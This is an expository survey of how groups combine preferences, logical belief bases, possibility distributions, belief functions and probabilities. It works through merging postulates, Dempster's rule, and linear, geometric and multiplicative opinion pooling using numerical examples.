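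George and Ozaki define a middle ground as a consistent set of statements that is not trivially true. If everyone's statements are consistent together, the middle ground must be equivalent to all of them combined. Otherwise, each statement in it must follow from some person's views and be compatible with each individual statement that anyone made. The middle ground must also be as strong as these conditions allow.

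Sometimes no such set exists. Suppose the members of a hiring committee consider only teaching and research experience. Each member cares about at least one of these, and neither kind of experience ever counts against a candidate. One member thinks a candidate with only teaching experience is at least as good as one with both, so research doesn't matter to this member. Another thinks the same about a candidate with only research experience, so teaching doesn't matter to that member. Every non-trivial preference that follows from the first member's view contradicts the second member's view, and vice versa.

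In other cases, there are several incompatible middle grounds. Suppose the members compare candidates on one skill at a time, in order of importance. One member prefers a candidate who can only teach to one who can only do research, and one who can only write to one who can only code. The other member has the opposite preference in both cases. The statement "Teaching and writing together are better than research and coding together" follows from the first member's preferences. It contradicts the second member's two preferences taken together but is compatible with each one separately, so it can be part of a middle ground. For the same reason, the opposite statement can be part of another. Neither result seems to be much of a middle ground, since each takes one member's side.

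When people compare options on one feature at a time, a computer can quickly check whether a middle ground exists, because it only has to test two statements per feature. If people can also care about totals, such as the number of adults and children combined, even checking whether a set of preferences is consistent is NP-complete, so probably no method is quick in every case.

### Richer types and the rules they allow

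For all these types, the choice of independent rules depends largely on what an agent who accepts some items must do about the others:

| Effect of the constraint | Examples | Independent rules that always meet it |
|---|---|---|
| It only forbids accepting certain items together | Attacks without cycles, axioms without contradictions | Rules with a veto or a high enough threshold |
| Accepting some items can require accepting another | Clusterings, incomplete rankings | Oligarchies |
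| It also requires accepting at least one of several items | Complete rankings, clusterings of four or more items that join at least one pair | Dictatorships |

The second and third rows assume unanimous and grounded rules. A small added requirement can narrow the possible rules from oligarchies to dictatorships. For incomplete rankings, Pini and colleagues proved in 2009 that only dictatorships remain if the group's ranking must have a candidate at least as good as all the others or one at least as bad as all the others. Endriss and Grandi show that this remains true even if the members' own rankings must meet the same condition.

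A richer language can also make compromise easier. Two items are either in the same cluster or in different ones, so a group that can't join them has to separate them. With an ontology, the group can often replace a disputed axiom with a weaker one, though it then has to decide which axiom to weaken and how far.

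## How are conflicting and uncertain beliefs merged?

Belief merging lets each agent submit any consistent set of logical formulas, instead of answers to a fixed list of questions. Computer scientists developed it to combine databases, sensor readings and expert opinions that may contradict one another. Each agent's formulas form a belief base, and the merged base must satisfy an integrity constraint, such as a budget or a law.

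In a standard example, a teacher asks three students which database languages they want to learn: SQL (S), Datalog (D) or O2 (O).

| | Wish | Formula | Acceptable courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | SQL or O2 or both, but no Datalog | K1 = (S or O) and not D | 100, 001, 101 |
| Student 2 | Either Datalog or O2 but not both, and no SQL | K2 = not S, and exactly one of D and O | 010, 001 |
| Student 3 | All three | K3 = S and D and O | 111 |

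The last column lists the worlds that each base allows. A world answers every basic question, here with one digit each for S, D and O, so 101 is a course with SQL and O2 but no Datalog. None of the eight worlds suits everyone, because Student 1 rejects Datalog and Student 3 insists on it. The students' bases express wishes, but the same methods apply to beliefs.

### What a merging rule should do

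Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, set out nine postulates for a merging rule, numbered IC0 to IC8:

| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| IC0 | The result satisfies the constraint |
| IC1 | The result is consistent if the constraint is |
| IC2 | If all the bases are consistent with one another and with the constraint, the result is simply all of them together with the constraint |
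| IC3 | Rewording a base or the constraint without changing its meaning doesn't change the result |
| IC4 | If two bases both satisfy the constraint, the result of merging them is compatible with both or with neither |
| IC5 and IC6 | If two groups' results have any worlds in common, the combined group's result is exactly those worlds |
| IC7 and IC8 | If a stricter constraint still allows some of the chosen worlds, the new result is exactly those worlds |

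By IC2, Students 1 and 2 would settle on 001 if they were the only students, since no other course suits both.

IC3 rules out some older methods. One of them pools all the formulas and considers every consistent selection that is as large as possible. Suppose one database contains the formulas "the shop sells tea" and "the shop sells coffee", and another contains "the shop doesn't sell coffee". There are two such selections, and both include tea. But if the first database instead stores the single formula "the shop sells tea and coffee", one of the selections leaves tea out. Pooling also ignores how many agents support each formula. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, three of four medical experts think a vaccine works for people over 65 and the fourth disagrees, but the pooled formulas leave the question open.

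IC4 is harder to defend. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez (2016), in *Impossibility in Belief Merging*, imagine that Anne and Bob have to choose one of four routes. Anne likes Route 1 best, then 2, 3 and 4. Bob prefers Route 4 and considers the others equally good. Route 1 seems a fair compromise because it isn't so bad for Bob, while Route 4 is Anne's last choice. IC4 forbids this result because it matches Anne's favourite and not Bob's.

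### Choosing the closest worlds

Konieczny and Pino Pérez proved that a rule satisfies all nine postulates exactly when it ranks the worlds for each profile in a way that meets six matching conditions, and returns the highest-ranked worlds that the constraint allows. The usual way to rank them is by Hamming distance, which here counts the digits in which two worlds differ. Since a base may allow several worlds, we measure the distance from a world w to a base K by the nearest of them:

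d(w, K) = the smallest value of d(w, w′) among the worlds w′ that K allows

For example, 110 is at distance 1 from K1, because changing one digit gives 100. The distances for all eight worlds are:

| World (S, D, O) | K1 | K2 | K3 | Sum | Distances, largest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3, 1, 1 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 010 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
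| 100 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2, 1, 0 |

The sum rule minimises the total distance. It keeps 001 and 101, so the merged base includes O2, excludes Datalog and leaves SQL open. The rule that Konieczny and Pino Pérez call Gmax compares the largest distances first, then the second largest, and so on. It keeps only 101, because 001 is two changes away from what Student 3 wants.

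If the timetable has room for at most one language, both rules choose 001. If it requires exactly two, both choose 101.

Comparing only the largest distance would leave a tie between 011, 101 and 110. This breaks IC6, because the same three worlds tie for Students 2 and 3 alone, and only 101 suits Student 1, so the combined group should choose 101. In *Morphologic for knowledge dynamics*, Bloch, Lang and colleagues (2018) describe merging as widening all the bases at once until they overlap. In this example, each step adds to each base every world one change away from those it already allows. After one step, the three bases overlap in exactly the three tied worlds.

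The result also depends on how distance is measured. The drastic distance is 0 if a base allows a world and 1 if it doesn't, however close the world is. With this measure, both the sum rule and Gmax choose 001, which satisfies two students, while no other world satisfies more than one.

### Majority and arbitration

The sum rule is a majority operator, which means that a view prevails if enough agents who hold it join the group. Gmax is an arbitration operator, which is designed to spread dissatisfaction evenly. The formal condition for arbitration favours middle options. If one agent prefers world A to B, another prefers A to C, and the two together are indifferent between B and C, then together they must prefer A to both.

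Konieczny and Pino Pérez show the difference with four people who own a block of flats. They are considering building a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park, but building two or more would raise the rent. Owners 1 and 2 want all three and don't care about the rent. Owner 3 wants nothing built and no rent increase. Owner 4 wants the tennis court and the car park without a rent increase.

| Outcome | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Owner 3 | Owner 4 | Sum |
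|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build all three, higher rent | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Tennis court only, same rent | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Car park only, same rent | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Under the sum rule, the owners build everything, although Owner 3 disagrees with every part of that plan. Under Gmax, they build either the tennis court or the car park, so no owner is more than two changes from an outcome they accept.

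Arbitration can give a small minority a lot of influence. Suppose three experts agree on eight unrelated statements, and a fourth takes the opposite view on all of them. Under the sum rule, the group view matches the three experts on all eight. Under Gmax, it matches each camp on four, and it would do the same if 300 experts disagreed with one. A proportional compromise would match the fourth expert on two of the eight statements, but neither rule produces it.

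### Compromises that nobody believes

Compromise can also give odd results when the question is factual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two financial experts. One predicts that four shares will all rise, and the other predicts that they will all fall. Gmax returns the six worlds in which exactly two shares rise. Both experts think the four shares will move in the same direction, but the merged view is that they won't.

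Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, in *Disjunctive Merging*, distinguish two meanings of unanimity that explain this. The first requires the result to allow any world that every base and the constraint allow, which IC2 already guarantees. The second requires the result to imply any statement that every base implies, provided the constraint allows at least one of the agents' worlds. Gmax violates the second in the shares example.

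A rule meets the second condition if it chooses only worlds that at least one agent allows, whenever the constraint permits this. One such rule compares the smallest distances first. In the shares example, it returns the two experts' own predictions and leaves open which is right. Konieczny and Pino Pérez find this restriction easier to justify for beliefs than for goals, though it can also make sense for decisions. If several doctors recommend different treatments, choosing one may be safer than mixing them.

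### How merging differs from judgment aggregation

The distance-based rules for judgments use the same idea, but belief merging requires less of the agents. It has no agenda, which is a fixed list of propositions that everyone must judge. An agent with no opinion on a question submits a base that allows either answer. A base can also violate the constraint. For example, Owner 4 wants two facilities without a rent increase. Merging still takes that wish into account, whereas judgment aggregation normally requires every input to be consistent with the constraint.

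A group that needs answers to particular questions can merge the agents' bases and derive the answers from the result, or derive each agent's answers first and then aggregate them. The two procedures can give different answers. For example, both financial experts answer yes when asked whether all four shares will move in the same direction, so any unanimous rule accepts the statement, but merging their bases with Gmax gives the answer no.

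Merging rules avoid the impossibility theorems by giving up independence, the requirement that the group compare each pair of worlds independently. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez consider agents who submit more detailed inputs called belief states, which consist of a belief base and possibly other information, such as a ranking of all worlds by plausibility. They show that if these states can vary widely enough, any merging rule that satisfies independence has a dictator.

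This theorem doesn't apply to plain formulas because they can't express enough different states. Its definition of a dictator is also weak, since the group must believe everything the dictator believes but may believe more. For example, the group could start with the worlds the dictator considers most plausible and use a second agent's ranking to choose among them.

### Degrees of possibility

A ranking shows which worlds are more plausible, but agents may also want to say how much they doubt each one. In possibility theory, an agent submits a possibility distribution, which gives every world a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible). Unlike probabilities, these numbers don't have to add up to 1, and an agent who knows nothing gives every world a 1.

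Suppose two historians are dating a letter:

| Decade | Historian 1 | Historian 2 | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840s | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1850s | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1860s | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 1870s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The necessity of a statement measures how certain it is. It equals 1 minus the possibility of the most plausible world in which the statement is false. Historian 1 is certain to degree 0.8 that the letter is from before 1860, because the most plausible later decade has a possibility of 0.2.

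Benferhat, Dubois and colleagues (2013), in *A principled analysis of merging operations in possibilistic logic*, compare several ways to combine such inputs. Taking the minimum is a conjunctive method, in which a decade remains plausible only if both historians find it plausible. This makes sense if both are reliable. Taking the maximum is a disjunctive method, which keeps whatever either historian finds plausible. It makes sense if at least one is reliable but we don't know which.

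The minimum is highest for the 1850s, but reaches only 0.6 there, so the historians' views conflict to degree 0.4. The maximum favours neither historian, but leaves the 1840s and the 1850s equally possible. It also wastes information when the sources agree or when one of them knows nothing. Adding a third historian with no idea of the date would leave the minimum unchanged, but the maximum would make every decade fully possible, including the 1870s, which the other two rule out.

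Another choice is whether agreement should increase certainty. If two agents are each certain of a statement to degree 0.6, each gives its negation a possibility of 0.4. Taking the minimum of the two possibilities leaves the certainty at 0.6. Multiplying them gives the negation a possibility of 0.16, which raises the certainty to 0.84. Multiplying is appropriate if the agents are independent sources, but not if one has copied the other.

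A serious conflict can also hide a minor point of agreement. Suppose one historian is certain to degree 0.5 that the letter is from before 1850, and the other is equally certain that it isn't. Both are certain to degree 0.1 that the writer was a woman. Taking the minimum gives all four combinations of date and sex a possibility of 0.5, so the shared belief disappears, an effect researchers call drowning. Multiplying preserves the belief here, but Benferhat and colleagues give a more complicated case where it doesn't.

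All these methods assume that the same number means the same thing to every agent. Konieczny and Pino Pérez consider this assumption reasonable for identical sensors but often unrealistic for agents that reason. For example, two historians who are equally confident in a claim might rate their confidence as 0.6 and 0.3.

### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's doctors

Belief functions can represent evidence that points to a group of possibilities without favouring any one of them. An agent divides a total mass of 1 among sets of possibilities. The belief in a statement is the total mass of the sets that imply it, and its plausibility is the total mass of the sets compatible with it.

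Historian 1's views correspond to a mass of 0.4 on the 1840s, 0.4 on "1840s or 1850s" and 0.2 on "1840s, 1850s or 1860s". The belief that the letter is from before 1860 is then 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, the same as its necessity. The plausibility of the 1850s is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, the same as its possibility.

The best-known way to combine two mass functions is Dempster's rule, named after the statistician Arthur Dempster. It multiplies the mass of each set B from one agent by the mass of each set C from the other, and assigns the product to their overlap. Some pairs have no overlap. If k is the total of their products, the rule discards k and rescales the rest so that it adds up to 1:

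m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs whose overlap is A] ÷ (1 − k)

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave a famous objection to Dempster's rule. Two doctors examine a patient. One assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. They agree only on the tumour, for which the product of their masses is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The products for conflicting diagnoses sum to k = 0.9999. The rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − k, which gives 1, so it makes a tumour certain even though both doctors considered it very unlikely.

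Several researchers responded by treating the conflict differently:

| Method | Treatment of the conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Discards it and rescales the rest | Tumour 1 |
| Smets | Leaves it on the empty set, as a contradiction | Contradiction 0.9999, tumour 0.0001 |
| Yager | Moves it to the set of all diagnoses | Any of the three 0.9999, tumour 0.0001 |
| Dubois and Prade | Moves each conflicting product to the union of the two sets | Meningitis or concussion 0.9801, meningitis or tumour 0.0099, concussion or tumour 0.0099, tumour 0.0001 |
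| Averaging | Takes the average of the two doctors' masses | Meningitis 0.495, concussion 0.495, tumour 0.01 |

One defence of Dempster's rule is that the strange result comes from the doctors' inputs, which rule out too much, and not from the rule. The first doctor gives no mass to concussion, and the second gives none to meningitis. If both doctors are completely reliable, a tumour is the only diagnosis left.

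A small change to the inputs supports this defence. Suppose we allow a 1% chance that each doctor's report is worthless by multiplying the doctor's masses by 0.99 and putting the remaining 0.01 on the set of all three diagnoses. Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion about 0.49 each, and the mass on a tumour falls from 1 to about 0.015. But such a large change also shows how sensitive the rule is to small doubts about the reports. Rules that multiply ordinary probabilities and rescale them have the same weakness.

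Denœux's *Information Fusion using Belief Functions* lists behaviour under high conflict as one limitation of Dempster's rule. Another is its assumption that the sources are distinct. If two doctors each give meningitis 0.6 and leave 0.4 on the set of all diagnoses, the rule raises meningitis to 0.84, even if one only read the other's notes.

### Principles for all these methods

There are now many rules to choose from. Smarandache, in *An In-Depth Look at Information Fusion Rules*, lists more than a dozen, most of them for belief functions. Dubois, Liu, Ma and Prade propose principles in *The basic principles of uncertain information fusion* that should apply to any formalism, from plain sets to imprecise probabilities. *Situation Theory and Channel theory as a Unified Framework* (2022) lists six such principles:

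| Principle | What it requires | A method that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Accept what every agent considers possible and reject what every agent rules out | Widening all the bases until they overlap |
| Information monotonicity | If compatible inputs become vaguer, the result must not become more precise | Treating silence on a question as a "no" |
| Consistency enforcement | Consistent inputs give a consistent result | Leaving conflict on the empty set |
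| Optimism | If the agents are compatible, assume that they are all reliable | Taking the maximum |
| Fairness | Every agent's input contributes to the result | Dictatorship |
| Insensitivity to vacuous information | An agent who knows nothing doesn't affect the result | Averaging |

Several of these resemble the postulates for merging formulas. IC1 enforces consistency, for example, and IC2 is a form of optimism.

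The principles help compare rules that look similar. If flu were a fourth possible diagnosis and both doctors ruled it out, Yager's method would violate unanimity, because it would still move 0.9999 of the mass to a set that includes flu. Dubois and Prade's method would not, because it moves conflict only to diagnoses that one of the doctors proposed. Dempster's answer is also consistent with unanimity, since a tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors allow. However, Dempster's rule gives no answer when the conflict is total, because it would divide by zero.

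A plain set is a possibility distribution that uses only 0 and 1, and a possibility distribution corresponds to a belief function whose sets are nested, as Historian 1's are. *Toward a General Framework for Information Fusion* therefore treats belief functions as the most general of the three formalisms.

Even with plain sets, the right rule depends on what an agent means by leaving a value out. Dubois and colleagues distinguish sets of all the values an agent considers possible from sets of only the most plausible ones. For sets of all possible values, their principles support finding the largest groups of compatible agents and accepting what any of these groups agrees on. Students 1 and 2 are compatible and agree on 001, while Student 3 is compatible with neither and wants 111, so the result is "001 or 111". If the students listed only their favourite courses, 101 may be a better choice,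 because it suits Student 1 and is one change away from what each of the others wants.

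## How should several probabilities become one?

Probabilities are the most familiar way to express an uncertain belief. Each agent's probabilities for all the possible outcomes must add up to 1, and so must the group's. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) imagine three epidemiologists who estimate the probability that polio will be gone by 2030. Anya says 20%, Bon 60% and Carys 70%. A government planning its spending on polio care might want a single figure.

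### Three ways to pool

A pooling function is an aggregation rule for probability distributions. Linear pooling takes a weighted average:

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

Here P₁(A) is the first agent's probability for event A, and the weights w₁ to wₙ are at least 0 and add up to 1. With equal weights, the epidemiologists' group probability is 0.5. If Carys gets a weight of 1/5 because her work has less to do with polio, and the others get 2/5 each, it is 0.46.

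Geometric pooling multiplies instead of adding. It starts with each single outcome x:

P(x) = c × P₁(x)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ

The weights again add up to 1, and the constant c rescales the results so that they also add up to 1. With equal weights, the epidemiologists' geometric averages are 0.438 for eradication and 0.458 for no eradication, or 0.489 and 0.511 after rescaling.

Multiplicative pooling leaves out the weights:

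P(x) = c × P₀(x) × P₁(x) × … × Pₙ(x)

P₀ is a distribution that the group fixes in advance. If it gives every outcome the same probability, it has no effect, and the epidemiologists' result is 0.467.

For a yes/no question, both methods are easier to follow using odds, which are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. A probability of 0.7 means odds of 7/3. Geometric pooling takes the geometric average of the agents' odds, and multiplicative pooling (without P₀) multiplies them.

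| Inputs | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 0.01, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Under multiplicative pooling, agreement makes the group more confident than any of its members. Under both methods that multiply probabilities, one agent's very low probability has a large effect on the result. If one agent gives an outcome zero probability, the group must too, as under Dempster's rule. These two methods therefore usually require every agent to give every outcome a positive probability.

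### Why deciding event by event means averaging

For probabilities, independence means that the group's probability for an event depends only on the agents' probabilities for that event. Unanimity requires the group to adopt any distribution that all the agents share. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that, with at least three possible outcomes, only linear pooling functions satisfy both.

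Suppose an epidemic may be mild, severe or absent, and all the experts but one are certain that there will be none. The remaining expert gives 0.1 to a mild epidemic and 0.1 to a severe one, so 0.2 to an epidemic of either kind. The group's probability for either kind must be the sum of its probabilities for mild and severe. The group must also use the same rule for "mild" and "either kind", because the two have the same probability whenever everyone rules out a severe epidemic. Doubling the expert's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 must therefore double the group's. By the same reasoning with other numbers, the group's probability is a fixed multiple of the expert's, and that multiple is the expert's weight.

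With only two outcomes, we can't split an event in this way, so other rules remain possible. The median of the epidemiologists' probabilities is 0.6 for eradication and 0.4 against, which add up to 1. With three outcomes, the medians may not add up to 1. If three experts submit (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), every median is 0.3 and the total is 0.9.

The theorem also rules out different weights for different events, even when agents have different specialities. Suppose one economist knows about recessions and gives a recession a probability of 0.7, while another knows about booms and gives a boom 0.6. A group that defers to each specialist assigns a total probability of 1.3 to two outcomes that can't both happen.

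In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) see a practical advantage in independence because it prevents anyone from changing the group's probability for snow by adding hail to the list of events. Geometric pooling lacks this protection. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two forecasters both give a dry day a probability of 1/2, but one gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, while the other reverses these figures. If the group pools only "rain" and "dry", its probability of a dry day is 0.5. If it pools all three outcomes, that probability becomes 0.51, which neither forecaster believes.

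But the objection to independence in the GDP example applies here too. Dietrich and List point out that the members' probabilities for snow and for wind seem relevant to the group's probability for "snow or wind".

### Averages for probabilities, dictators for judgments

For yes/no judgments, conditions much like these lead to dictatorship. Dietrich and List (2010), in *The aggregation of propositional attitudes*, explain the difference by treating both cases as one problem, in which an attitude assigns a value to each proposition. The value can be any number from 0 to 1 for probabilities, but only 0 (reject) or 1 (accept) for judgments.

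They impose universality, collective rationality, independence and implication preservation, which requires that if everyone's attitudes are compatible with "if p then q", the group's are too. This last condition is stronger than unanimity, and the court that accepts a finding only when every judge does would violate it. If one judge finds a valid contract but no breach, and another finds a breach but no valid contract, both believe that there was a valid contract or a breach, but the court accepts neither finding.

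When the propositions are closely enough connected, only weighted averages meet all four conditions. Any weights work for probabilities, but for judgments the average must be exactly 0 or 1. If a member with a weight of 0.4 accepts a proposition that everyone else rejects, the average is 0.4, which is not a judgment. To avoid this, one member must have a weight of 1 and everyone else 0.

The climate panel can avoid its contradiction by using probabilities between 0 and 1. If we write each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as 0, the averages are 2/3 for the high concentration, 2/3 for the link and 1/3 for the ice-free ocean. These probabilities are coherent, because two fairly likely premises can have an unlikely conclusion. The contradiction returns if the panel then accepts every statement with a probability above one half.

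Suppose agents and the group may use only a limited set of probabilities, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Bradley and Wagner showed in 2012 that, under certain conditions, the group must then always adopt the probabilities of one agent, a dictator. Rounding the averages doesn't help, because the results may not add up to 1. If two agents submit (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the averages are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, and rounding up gives a total of 1.1.

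### Lost independence

"Independence" also has a second meaning, which concerns events and not rules. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability of both is then the product of their probabilities. Suppose two experts each consider A and B independent:

| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
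| Expert 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

The group gives the conjunction of A and B a probability of 0.41, rather than the 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 it would give if it also considered them independent. Learning A would therefore raise its probability for B from 0.5 to 0.82. That makes sense if the average expresses doubt about which expert is right, because A supports Expert 1, who also expects B. It makes less sense as a summary of the experts' opinions, since both consider A and B independent.

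Elkin and Pettigrew argue that losing independence can cost a group money. In their example, Bill and Sue average their probabilities for a coin toss and the weather, which both consider independent. They sell a bookmaker four $1,000 bets, one on each combination of heads or tails with rain or no rain. They price two of the bets at the averages and the other two as if the toss and the weather were still independent. The four prices total $947.50, and exactly one bet will win, so they are certain to lose $52.50. However, the loss comes from mixing two sets of prices. If Bill and Sue had used the averages for all four bets, they would have collected exactly $1,000 and broken even.

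Geometric pooling gives the right answer for the two experts, 0.25, but it doesn't always preserve independence either. Suppose both experts give 0.25 to each of the four combinations of A and B, but "A and B" can happen in two ways. One expert gives these two ways probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, and the other reverses them. Geometric pooling over all five outcomes gives "A and B" a probability of about 0.21, while the product of the group's probabilities for A and for B is about 0.22.

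Dietrich and List doubt that a group should preserve every judgment of independence, since some are accidental. They find it more plausible to preserve only those that reflect how causes work, such as the belief that coins don't affect the weather.

### Evidence that everyone sees

The result of averaging can also depend on whether it is done before or after the agents learn something. The following example is adapted from Yang's *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024). Alice and Bob each give probabilities for no disease outbreak, a mild one and a severe one, and then everyone learns that there is an outbreak.

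| | None | Mild | Severe | Mild, given an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Bob | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Geometric pool | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

If the group averages first and then updates on the news, its probability for a mild outbreak is 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.34) = 0.32. If Alice and Bob update first, they reach 0.80 and 0.20, which average 0.50. Geometric pooling gives 0.50 in either order.

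Geometric pooling gives the same result whether people update on evidence before or after they pool. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply each outcome's probability by its likelihood L, which is the probability of the evidence if that outcome is true, and then rescale. If everyone updates before pooling, the likelihood enters the pooled result as the factor L^w₁ × … × L^wₙ. Since the weights add up to 1, this product equals L, the same factor the group would use if it pooled first.

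*Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) notes that the weights must add up to 1 for pooling and updating to give the same result in either order. Multiplicative pooling counts shared evidence once for each agent. Suppose two doctors each give an illness a probability of 0.5, and then both see a test result that is twice as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones. If they update first, each reaches 2/3, and multiplying their odds gives a probability of 0.8. If they pool first and then update, they reach 2/3. Elkin and Pettigrew state that the order makes no difference for any multiplicative rule, but they consider only evidence that rules out some outcomes and doesn't favour any of the rest over the others. The likelihoods are then all 0 or 1, so multiplying by them more than once changes nothing.

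Dietrich and List warn that if the order matters, someone could manipulate the group by choosing when to release information. Yang replies that the order sometimes should matter. Alice gave an outbreak a probability of only 0.2, while Bob gave it 0.8, so news of the outbreak suggests that Bob is the better forecaster. Averaging first takes this into account. Its answer, 0.32, equals the average of the updated views with a weight of 0.2 for Alice and 0.8 for Bob. Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 that, in general, each agent's weight changes in proportion to the probability they gave the evidence. A group that updates first has only the new probabilities, so it can't tell who gave the outbreak a higher probability.

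Yang therefore proposes requiring the order to make no difference only when all the experts gave the evidence the same probability. This requirement and two conditions on respecting unanimous views together lead to linear pooling.

### Evidence that only one person has

*Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich, 2010) shows that even when everyone gives a hypothesis the same probability, the group should sometimes give it a different one. Suppose two jurors start from the same prior, the probability they had before either saw any private evidence. Each then notices something different, and each ends up believing with probability 0.7 that the defendant is guilty.

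By Bayes' rule, a juror's new odds are the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the defendant is guilty divided by its probability if not. We can therefore work out how strong each juror's evidence was without knowing what it was, by dividing the new odds by the prior odds. If the two pieces of evidence are independent once we fix whether the defendant is guilty, their likelihood ratios multiply. Writing o₁ and o₂ for the jurors' new odds and o for the prior odds, we get:

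group odds = o × (o₁/o) × (o₂/o) = o₁ × o₂ ÷ o

Each juror's odds are 7/3, and the product of the two is 49/9. From a prior of 0.5, the prior odds are 1, so the group's odds are 49/9 and its probability is 49/58, or about 0.84. From a prior of 0.9, the prior odds are 9, so the group's odds are 49/81 and its probability is about 0.38.

| Prior | Each person's probability | Two people together | Five people together |
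|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

In the last row, everyone considers guilt likely but the group should not, because each person came down from 0.9 to 0.7 after seeing evidence of innocence that the others have not seen. No rule that uses only current probabilities can get both the first and the last row right, because those probabilities are the same in both.

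For n people and any number of hypotheses, the formula becomes:

P(x) = c × P₁(x) × … × Pₙ(x) ÷ p(x)ⁿ⁻¹

Here p is the common prior. This is multiplicative pooling with P₀ proportional to 1/pⁿ⁻¹. Each of the n people's probabilities includes the prior, so this factor removes the n − 1 extra copies from their product.

The prior must include everything the members all know. Suppose two jurors start at 0.5, a report that both have read takes them to 0.6, and private observations then take each of them to 0.7. The prior is 0.6, and the group should reach 0.78 rather than the 0.84 that a prior of 0.5 would give. If shared evidence alone had taken them to 0.7, the prior would be 0.7 and so would the result. When several members share information that others lack, Dietrich needs a more complicated formula.

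If members start from different priors, the group needs a prior of its own. Dietrich suggests pooling the members' priors geometrically, because any differences between them come from how people interpret the same information. For example, suppose one juror moved from 0.5 to 0.7 and the other from 0.9 to 0.7. The group's prior is then 0.75, and its final probability is about 0.64.

Dietrich and List proved in 2014 that only multiplicative pooling functions always give the same result whether one person learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. Geometric pooling gives too little weight to evidence that only one person has. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two people with the same prior study the bias of a coin. One sees 20 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 80 heads in 200. The geometric pool of their views is what one person would believe after seeing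 50 heads in 150 tosses, although between them they have seen 100 heads in 300.

### Which rule suits which purpose?

Dietrich and List conclude that averaging can be justified as fair but not as a good use of evidence. To use evidence well, they recommend geometric pooling when agents interpret the same information differently, and multiplicative pooling when their information is private.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give averaging a larger role. They ask how the numbers arose, and derive the rule that gives the correct probability in each case. If the two numbers are right for two alternative cases, and we don't know which case applies, the average is exactly right. For example, a patient may have one of two types of a disease, with a different chance of recovery for each. Adding Dietrich and List's case of shared information gives four answers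 for inputs of 0.3 and 0.8:

| What the numbers mean | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chances in two equally likely cases, one of which applies | Average | 0.55 |
| Different readings of the same evidence | Geometric | 0.57 |
| Conclusions from independent evidence and a prior of 0.5 | Multiplicative | 0.63 |
| Chances of two independent events, either of which is enough | p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ | 0.86 |

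All four results are above one half, so the rules would score the same on a test that counts only correct yes/no answers. But a hospital that treats patients only when the probability is above 0.6 would act on only two of the results.

Real forecasters usually share some of their information. A compromise called extremizing takes the geometric average of their odds and raises it to a power greater than 1. With two forecasters, a power of 1 is geometric pooling and a power of 2 is multiplicative pooling. If both say 0.7, a power of 1.5 gives 0.78. Tammet and colleagues cite two 2014 studies in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

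Elkin and Pettigrew think it is often better to ask what the group needs the number for than to compare lists of axioms. They favour averaging when the members must be able to endorse the number, because for any result that isn't a weighted average, there is another that every member expects to be more accurate. This argument leaves out what members could learn from each other's evidence. On the usual measure, the squared difference between a probability and the truth (1 or 0), each of the two jurors expects an error of 0.21 from a group probability of 0.7 and 0.23 from 0.84. Both would therefore object to 0.84, but only because neither has taken the other's evidence into account.

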